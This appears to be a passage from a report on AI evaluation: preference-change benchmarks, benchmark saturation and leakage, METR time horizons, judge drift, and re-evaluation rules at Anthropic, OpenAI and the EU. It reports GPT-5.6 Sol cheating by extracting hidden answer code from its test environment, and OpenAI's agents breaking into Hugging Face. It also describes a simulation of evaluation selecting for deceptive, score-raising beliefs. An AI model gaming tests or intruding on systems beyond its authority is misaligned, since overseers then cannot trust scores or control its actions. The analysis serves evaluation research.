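The assistant also has to infer what a new request means. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, classifies how users' interests develop. In 77% of its cases, users keep returning to the same interest, and in 8%, a new interest gradually grows. Other cases are sudden bursts of activity, which may reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. Ten searches for baby clothes might mean a user is pregnant or needs a present for a friend.

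### Whether models notice a changed preference

Several recent benchmarks test whether an assistant uses the latest version of a preference. *EvoArena* (2026) includes a test that gives about 85% of eligible preferences a planned series of one to five changes. This is useful for testing whether a model can find the current preference, but it is a poor guide to how readily an assistant should assume that a preference has changed, because a model tuned on such data could learn to expect change everywhere.

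Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten users over periods of up to three months. In the longest histories, 18% of memory operations update a stored item and 19% delete one. Their score rewards an answer for including valid information and penalises it for using outdated information:

score = max(0, share of valid items included − λ × share of outdated items used)

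The weight λ is the fraction of checked items that are outdated. Suppose a user has grown bored of one director's films, and a good recommendation should mention three current tastes. One of the four items checked is outdated, so λ is 0.25. An answer that mentions all three current tastes but also suggests a film by that director scores 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75. This penalty is mild if the user has asked the assistant to stop suggesting those films.

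Uddin and colleagues found that models often reused invalid memories and that specialised memory systems helped only slightly. But all six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, to write their answers, while the models tested without memory systems included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison therefore understates what a good memory system could add to a stronger model.

In those histories, users tell the assistant that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case in which users mention only the event that caused the change. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never states the new preference. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. When a preference has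 changed, one of the four wrong answers usually matches the old preference.

If models spread their errors evenly, they would choose that answer in 25% of their mistakes. All 25 models chose it more often, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. For two of the newest models, adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, but giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. This suggests that they had trouble inferring the new preference and finding the right conversation wasn't the main difficulty.

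To set a realistic rate of change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks, which is longer than the two weeks of the kidney experiments and shorter than the two-year gaps in the General Social Survey. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the event and again about two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

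These are observed changes in real people's answers, unlike the drifts in Son and colleagues' experiments. But the 17.5% is a raw count, and some ratings would have changed without any event. Planned events that never took place could provide a comparison. Two ratings also can't show whether a change lasted.

The same figure partly explains the models' errors. If more than four in five events leave preferences largely unchanged, it is often sensible to guess that a user's old preference still holds after a promotion. But the bias remained even when the user had expressed the relevant preference within two weeks of the question, so this can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark also keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations, which lowers scores and helps explain why ten models did worse than random guessing.

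A real assistant could also ask the new chief executive whether she still likes Socratic discussion, which the multiple-choice format doesn't allow. Her reply would supply the missing sentence. Asking after every event would soon become tiresome, so the assistant would need to ask only when a wrong guess matters.

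## Why tests themselves go out of date

A developer that retrains its assistant needs a test to tell whether the new version is better. But a test that separated good models from bad ones a year ago may no longer do so, even if the test hasn't changed.

### Four ways a test can fail

A test *saturates* when scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly, a much better model can answer at most three more. *Leakage*, also called contamination, happens when questions or answers get into a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. Individual questions can also be faulty, so that a correct answer fails or a bad one passes. A test with none of these problems can still measure the wrong thing, because people now use the system for other tasks or value other qualities in its answers.

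Rerunning the same test averages out chance differences between runs and picks up changes in the model, but it fixes none of these problems.

| Failure | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Strong models look alike | Add harder questions |
| Leakage | Memory passes for skill | Write new questions and keep them private |
| Faulty questions or scoring | Scores are too low or too high | Repair or remove the faulty parts, then re-score stored answers or run the repaired questions |
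| Poor match with current use | Scores describe tasks that matter less now | Reweight the old questions if they cover current use, otherwise write new ones |

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark built from real bug reports and improvements in open-source software. A model gets a problem description and the code as it stood before the fix, and it solves the problem if its changed code passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

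OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% turned out to be faulty. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

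OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it audited only problems that a model had trouble solving. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best model's 80.9%.

Leakage can lift a model above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. On a 500-problem test, 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month improvement. This doesn't show that leakage produced the improvement, since earlier models may have solved some of the same 31.

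OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. That is strong evidence that they had seen those problems in training, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after finding much less leakage in it. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken.

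These faults don't always stop a model from passing, because the best score is higher than the share of sound tasks. With 200 broken tasks, 531 (72.6%) are sound. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but the agents found this fault in only about 30 tasks. The model must have passed the rest despite missing or misleading instructions, perhaps by a good guess or from memory. Evaluators have to remove the broken tasks and re-score each model on the others, because adding a fixed amount to every score would not correct for this.

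### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

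To estimate h, METR needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains why this became a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had enlarged its suite in January 2026, but in a February progress report METR (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

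When a model is close to a test's ceiling, results on very easy tasks can greatly change the estimate of its time horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

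An error in METR's method had a similar effect. Its fitting procedure penalised steep curves, so all the curves came out slightly too flat and strong models' horizons came out too long. When METR removed the penalty in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. This kind of fault takes the least work to fix, because METR only had to refit the curves to results it already had.

Cheating is harder to fix. A new model can ruin a test years after it was written by exploiting a flaw that earlier models never found. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded,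 and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

In a further METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

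### When the test stops resembling the work

Open-ended tasks address a complaint that longer tasks alone would not. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks are too unlike real work for us to learn much about it from the results. He quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few limit resources or punish mistakes. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this bias is hard to avoid when evaluators choose tasks they can mark mechanically.

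Internal company figures support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. After its March correction, METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The gap is smaller than it looks because METR's times are for people new to a task, and a researcher who already knows the code would finish the same work sooner. Success rose on OpenAI's tasks as it had on METR's, so METR's benchmark was a better guide to the direction of change than to how much work an agent could take over.

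Tests of an assistant's behaviour can fall behind in the same way. By the time of the GPT-4o update, people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice much more often, and OpenAI's tests had not kept up.

### Comparing scores from two versions of a test

Repairing a test changes what its scores mean, which makes them hard to compare with earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI developers keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones, so there is no single series of scores from which to draw a trend.

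METR dealt with this by re-scoring old models. For its January 2026 update, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It then ran 14 earlier models on the new suite. Two of them show why this was necessary:

| | 50% horizon of a GPT-4 version | 50% horizon of GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the old suite | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 16 |
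| Both on the new suite | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 59 |
| GPT-4 on the old suite, GPT-5 on the new | 8.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 25 |

Comparing GPT-4's published score with GPT-5's new one gives a ratio of 25, which neither suite supports. Re-scoring makes the comparison consistent, but the two suites still give different results. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one.

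METR changed the software that runs the tests in the same update. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators comparing models keep the tasks, scoring, budget and software the same, or use a fixed set of software options. It cites a UK government test in which letting a model process and write ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%. If evaluators had introduced the larger budget along with a new model, the gain would have looked like progress in the model.

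Re-scoring is possible only while the old models still run. METR left out 19 of the 33 models in its earlier data, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to the software. When an old model is gone, evaluators can use questions that appear in both versions of the test. *Item-response theory*, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

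P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a question in place of the second answer. Suppose the old model scored 64% on the old test and 60% on the questions both tests share. The new model scores 58% on the new test but 70% on the shared questions. Its overall score is lower, but its score on the shared questions suggests it is better. If questions within each set are equally difficult, its ability is higher by log(0.7/0.3) − log(0.6/0.4), or 0.44. The old model would then have scored about 47% on the new test, 11 points below the new model.

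The same theory can be used to check whether equal steps on a scale are equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) applied it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a human 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that point difficulty rises steadily with human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So even if the horizon doubles at a constant rate, models may not be improving at a constant rate.

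*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, looked at errors in the human times instead. These errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. METR's new selection of tasks had shortened the doubling time by about 20%, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more here than the precision of the human times.

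### When the judges change

Many tests of an assistant have no answer key and depend on people's judgement. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people revise their criteria while they grade. A rater might grade fifty answers before she notices that many end with a needless offer of further help, and then start marking answers down for it. She is now judging by a different standard from the one she used for the first fifty, though she may feel she has only worked out what she wanted all along.

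If a grader becomes stricter during the day and grades the old model's answers in the morning and the new model's in the afternoon, her stricter standard will look like a decline in the model. A company can avoid this by mixing the two models' answers in random order. It can also include some of the morning's answers in the afternoon's batch to measure how much her standard has changed.

Companies increasingly use a language model as the judge, which makes grading cheap but adds another component that can change. When the supplier replaces the judge with a newer version, scores can move even if the assistant's answers stay the same. Let g be the share of answers that are good, s the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f the share of bad answers that it passes. Then:

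pass rate = s·g + f·(1 − g)

Suppose 70% of the answers are good. An old judge that passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones gives a pass rate of 69.5%. A new judge that passes 85% of good answers and 5% of bad ones gives 61%. The measured pass rate falls by 8.5 points, although the answers are the same and the new judge is better at catching bad ones.

If the company knows s and f, it can solve the equation for g:

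g = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

For the new judge this gives (0.61 − 0.05) / 0.80, the correct 70%. People have to grade a sample of the same answers to estimate s and f. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every assistant, which is false if the judge favours a particular style of writing.

Human grades aren't a perfect reference either. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and the agent-assisted review started from the same 286 tasks, but the engineers found 49 more broken ones. They agreed with the agents about the kind of fault in only 74% of cases.

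### A procedure with anchor items

*Anchor items* are questions that evaluators keep unchanged from one version of a test to the next. They can reveal changes in the model, the judge and the test, provided that the company stores old answers along with the questions. A company could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 200 questions that cover the main uses and range from easy to very hard. Keep them private.
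2. Store several models' answers to each question, with the human verdicts and the instructions that the raters followed.
3. Before each evaluation, have the current judge grade the stored answers. If the verdicts have changed, find out why before grading any new model.
4. Run the new model on the anchors and on the new questions, with the same tools and budget. Use the anchors to put its score on the old scale.
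5. Look for anchors on which the new model gains far more than it does on the rest. These may have leaked.
6. Replace some of the anchors, perhaps a quarter, and run the old and new ones on the same model before retiring any.

With 200 anchors and a score of 70%, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the set can detect a ten-point change but not a one-point change. The set also needs to include very hard questions, even if every current model fails them, because otherwise the anchors will saturate along with the rest of the test.

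An anchor that suddenly becomes easy is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove leakage. When METR left out public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours. The model had done far better than its predecessor on four public research tasks, with success on one rising from 0% to 100%. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of that type. The high scores appear legitimate to METR.

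Anchors can also preserve an outdated standard, such as an old tax threshold or a style that raters no longer like. If a new panel rejects a stored answer, the company should record the new verdict beside the old one, because it needs the old verdict to interpret past scores and the new one to judge the current model.

### Selecting models with the same imperfect test

An outdated test can mislead developers about a model and also affect how the model develops, because developers use test scores to decide which changes to keep. When they modify a system many times and select the modifications with fixed, imperfect metrics, the system can move away from the behaviour they intended. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) call this danger the *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*.

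The third version of Llama 2 was better overall but worse at rhyming, which is a small example of how this could happen. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of damaging some quality that the tests don't cover, and nothing later repairs it. After 50 updates, the chance that at least one caused such damage is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, even though every update passed the tests. Meta did repair the rhyming, because its researchers read the model's writing as well as its scores. The hypothesis therefore fully applies only where people rely on metrics alone.

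Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied a similar process in a simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which can be negative, and a signal, which is its effect on the model's score in a fixed alignment test. Models with higher scores are more likely to have copies in the next generation. The correlation ρ between signal and value represents the quality of the test. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, and the share of such beliefs at the start is:

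1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% for a worthless test (ρ = 0) and still about 10% for a good one (ρ = 0.8).

After many rounds of selection, the average test score was about 0.4 whatever the value of ρ. But true value was 0.40 with 0% deceptive beliefs when the test was perfect, and −0.03 with 35% deceptive beliefs when it was worthless. A developer who saw only the scores could not have told the two cases apart.

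These results support a weaker claim than the hypothesis. With the worthless test, true value ended near its starting point of zero, so selection made the models neither better nor worse on average. With a better test, selection improved them. In another version, Eicher added a group of deceptive beliefs that scored as well as the beneficial ones, and true value fell to zero when this group made up 30% of the pool. The danger of repeated selection therefore depends on how often a real modification raises the score while doing harm, a figure that Eicher assumed in the simulation and did not measure.

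Eicher also let the test change between generations by adding questions aimed at poorly covered beliefs and dropping redundant ones. Deception fell significantly while test scores stayed high only when evaluators also got better at recognising true value and new beliefs entered the population. This suggests that replacing old questions won't be enough if the people who write the new ones are still mistaken about which behaviour is good.

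## How often developers and regulators re-evaluate models, and at what cost

Even a sound test describes a model only at the time of testing, so developers and regulators need a rule for when to test again. They use three triggers: a date, a rise in training compute or capability, and an event such as a release or an incident. Each trigger misses changes the others would catch, so Anthropic and OpenAI now combine them.

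### Testing by the calendar

A fixed schedule is the easiest rule for outsiders to check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted one in September 2023, when the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks required evaluations every three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round during the first year three days late. The evaluators had used the extra days to improve *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers.

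In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months of accumulated improvements. According to a changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how much better the slower tests were. If a company tests every h months and each test detects a problem with probability p, the mean delay before detection is h(1/p − 1/2), by the formula given earlier for shocks. A six-monthly test that catches 90% of problems has a mean delay of 3.7 months. A quarterly test has a shorter mean delay if it catches more than about 58%. Anthropic's argument is plausible but unproven, because its explanation includes no detection rates.

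Any rule that requires evaluations on fixed dates leaves the time between them uncovered. Illinois' annual audits start in 2028, and if an auditor came every January, a model released in February would wait eleven months for its first audit. Such a rule also makes a company pay to test models that haven't changed.

### Testing when compute or capability rises

When growth in compute triggers re-evaluation, evaluations happen more often as development speeds up. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set evaluations for every doubling of *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase, alongside its six-month limit.

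Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months and quadruples every 7.6 months. If it rose 81-fold a year instead, it would reach the policy's fourfold trigger for re-evaluation every 3.8 months, without any change to the policy.

But a developer that counted only training compute would miss improvements made without much new training. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. In the UK government test mentioned earlier, just letting a model process and write more text produced gains of up to 59%.

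A developer could track a model's capability to decide when to re-evaluate it, but then it has to test the model to find out whether a test is due. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the successor to the 2023 version, covers incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so someone has to notice the increase before that provision can be applied.

How often a company re-evaluates also depends on which earlier model it uses as the baseline. Suppose it re-evaluates whenever a capability score doubles, and each update raises the score by 20%. Comparing each version with the one before would never trigger another test, but comparing it with the last version tested would trigger one at the fourth update, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07. Anthropic's current rule for extra reports takes the safer approach and compares against every model whose risks the company has already analysed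 in public.

### Testing after an event

Some events that trigger re-evaluation are planned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by OpenAI staff, and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier checkpoint, requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints like these avoid the delay of a monthly schedule, under which a model released the day after an evaluation waits almost a month for the next one.

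Unplanned events can also prompt changes at times when no scheduled review would have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped many research runs and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

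Waiting for an incident before re-evaluating a model means that the harm comes first. Someone also has to notice the harm, and before July OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Slow changes, such as users gradually coming to rely on an outdated assistant, are even harder to catch this way because no single day stands out enough to prompt an incident report.

### What the current rules require

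In December 2025, nine of the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published addressed how often to evaluate models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was one of the nine. The policies of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not address frequency. A policy could count towards the nine without setting a strict interval, so the count doesn't show how often companies test their models.

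Anthropic's policy has changed considerably since the version METR examined. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It promises another within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research.

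Neither case covers an old model that people start using in a new way. If customers connected an already analysed model to power stations, these rules would let Anthropic wait for the next Risk Report. The 30 days begin when the company reaches its conclusion, even if the model became dangerous earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies before a new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold existing safeguards don't address. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its *Model Report*, a record of risks and safeguards, if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Such reasons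 could include further training, a riskier use or a serious incident.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code. If OpenAI skips an update because a new model is three weeks away and then delays that model, the old report stays in place. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

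Much of this re-evaluation follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which its chairs call a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a developer that signs gives regulators a Model Report before putting a model on the market and reassesses its whole framework at least every 12 months. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, lists the steps in order in *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*: lighter tests at suitable points in development, a full risk assessment before release, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before any update to the Model Report.

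| Rule | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Every 3–6 months | Publish a report on all models in scope |
| Anthropic, extra analyses | On releasing a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier internal one | Publish an analysis of that model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Before a deployment that could reach a new danger threshold | Run automated tests, with deeper study if needed |
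| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Every six months, or when the case for accepting the risk is in doubt | Decide whether to update the Model Report, or update it |
| EU Code of Practice | Before a model reaches the market, and at least yearly | Submit a Model Report, and reassess the framework |

### A new report is not a new test

The table mixes testing with reporting. Testing produces evidence about a model, and in a report the developer explains to others how it interprets that evidence. A company can test every night and publish twice a year, and it can publish a new report that relies partly on old tests.

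Anthropic publishes its reports three to six months apart. Each describes the company's models and actions on a chosen date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this allowance so that staff wouldn't have to work last-minute changes into a report meant to stay useful for months. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one may therefore describe the company as it was seven months ago. Between reports, Anthropic also publishes *system cards* when it releases new models.

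OpenAI's six-monthly rule requires only a decision, not necessarily a new report or a full round of tests. The company may run lighter tests to decide, for example after releasing an updated model. But to know that capabilities "have not materially changed", it needs some recent evidence about them. If it relied on the absence of complaints, it could use the exception to skip the tests that might show capabilities had changed.

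About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to review whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right. A full external review of a Risk Report assesses those conclusions, and Anthropic will ask the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The company guarantees a full review only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and has significant redactions, or if its oversight trust asks for one.

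### Dangerous capabilities and what users want

All the rules in the table concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. None requires a company to ask users or raters whether their preferences have changed, so a company could meet every deadline while its assistant still answers in a style that people stopped liking a year ago.

*Harmful manipulation* is the risk in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that comes closest to the problem of an AI changing people's preferences. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not yet set risk levels for it, though it has for cyberattacks and weapons. It thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for political influence campaigns, where the harm depends on how many people a message reaches. It is less convincing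 for an assistant that slowly makes its users easier to please, because that change would look like a rise in satisfaction and be hard to detect.

For ordinary behaviour, OpenAI publishes the *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should act. The company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version. Revising such a document changes what the company is aiming for but doesn't measure whether users' preferences have changed.

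### How much changes between evaluations

METR's time horizons give a rough measure of how fast capability changes. On its newer set of tasks, the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Rounding this to four months, the growth over m months is:

growth = 2^(m/4)

Horizons therefore grow 1.7-fold in three months, 2.8-fold in six and eightfold in a year. Seven months can pass between the events in one Risk Report and the publication of the next, and horizons grow 3.4-fold in that time.

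A company can allow for this growth by acting before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. If the company tests every six months, it should act when the horizon reaches about 14 hours, because 2.8-fold growth before the next test would bring it to roughly 40. With yearly tests, it would have to act at five hours. Delays in finishing the test or installing safeguards would lower these thresholds further.

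Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute. With a test at every fourfold rise, this leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare, or about 2.2 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year. Anthropic later dropped the fixed number, explaining that its techniques could not give confident predictions about buffers. A company without a reliable buffer has more reason to test often.

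These growth rates don't measure how fast preferences drift. A model may progress from six-hour programming tasks to 12-hour ones while its users still want the same things. Kiley and Vaisey found that few survey respondents changed their views for good over four years, so multiplying preference drift by 2.8 every six months would be wrong. Greater capability can still change the environment a model works in, because people bring new kinds of work to a stronger assistant.

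### The interval with the lowest cost

Testing more often costs money, and testing less often lets problems grow. Suppose an evaluation costs c and returns the daily loss to zero, because the company fixes whatever it finds. The loss then grows by L each day, so it is Lt a day after t days. With an evaluation every h days, the average cost per day is:

c/h + Lh/2

Setting the derivative, −c/h² + L/2, to zero gives:

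best h = √(2c/L)

If an evaluation costs $50,000 and the daily loss grows by $1,000 each day, the best interval is 10 days.

| Interval | Evaluations, per day | Loss, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 10 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 days | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 90 days | $556 | $45,000 | $45,556 |
| 180 days | $278 | $90,000 | $90,278 |

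A company that picks an interval half or twice as long as the best one pays only 25% more, so it doesn't need precise figures, though large mistakes are expensive. It can also use the formula to find how fast losses must grow to justify a given interval. If each evaluation costs $50,000, an interval of 180 days is the cheapest only if the daily loss grows by about $3 each day.

For preferences, L can be calculated from the random walk used earlier, in which the expected squared error grows by q a day. If q is 0.01 and each unit of squared error costs the company $100,000 a day in lost business, L is $1,000. If preferences instead move steadily in one direction, the squared error grows with the square of time, so the daily loss is Kt² and the best interval is (3c/2K)^(1/3), which is again 10 days when K is $75. An evaluation that costs eight times as much would double this interval but multiply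 the one from the square-root formula by 2.8.

The formula is much less useful for catastrophes. For an accident that would cost $10 billion and whose daily probability rises by one in ten million every day, L is again $1,000, but nobody can estimate such a probability well. If the true value of L could be ten times higher or lower, the best interval could be anything from 3 to 32 days. A company would do better to set the largest risk it will accept and calculate the interval from that, as with the 40-hour tasks.

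### When a test takes longer than the interval

Suppose each evaluation takes d days, and the company can correct a problem only when the result arrives. By then the result is already d days old, and it ages by another h days before the next one replaces it. The average daily cost becomes:

c/h + L(d + h/2)

The best interval h doesn't change, because the cost of waiting for results, Ld, is the same whatever the interval. If an evaluation takes 60 days, a company that keeps to its 10-day interval has six running at once and pays $70,000 a day, of which $60,000 comes from waiting. If it can run only one at a time, the interval is 60 days and the cost is about $91,000 a day. Shortening the evaluation by a day saves $1,000 a day if evaluations overlap, and about $1,500 a day if they run one at a time, because the interval shrinks too.

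Laboratory trials take a long time to run and publish. Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices with practical biology in a trial that ran from June to August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold between June and February, so the published results describe much weaker models than the current ones. Running trials more often wouldn't shorten the wait for each result.

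A slow trial can still improve the fast tests. If researchers also give the models in the trial a quick written test, they learn how a given score relates to how much a model helps people in the laboratory. They can then give the written test to every new model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the work in a similar way. Automated tests come first, and "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model, check their results. The link between score and help may not hold for a model much more capable than those in the trial, so researchers have to repeat the trial now and then.

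Splitting the work between a quick test and a slow evaluation can also save money. Suppose the quick test costs $2,000 and catches problems that account for $800 of the $1,000 daily growth in loss, while only the $50,000 slow evaluation catches the rest. The formula gives an interval of about 2 days for the quick test and 22 days for the slow evaluation. The total is about $6,300 a day, compared with $10,000 for the slow evaluation alone.

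A company can also act before a slow evaluation ends. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of tests that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, but the company had tightened its monitoring of the model straight away. Acting on a provisional result reduces the loss caused by delay from Ld to whatever the temporary precautions fail to prevent, but it occasionally means responding to a false alarm.

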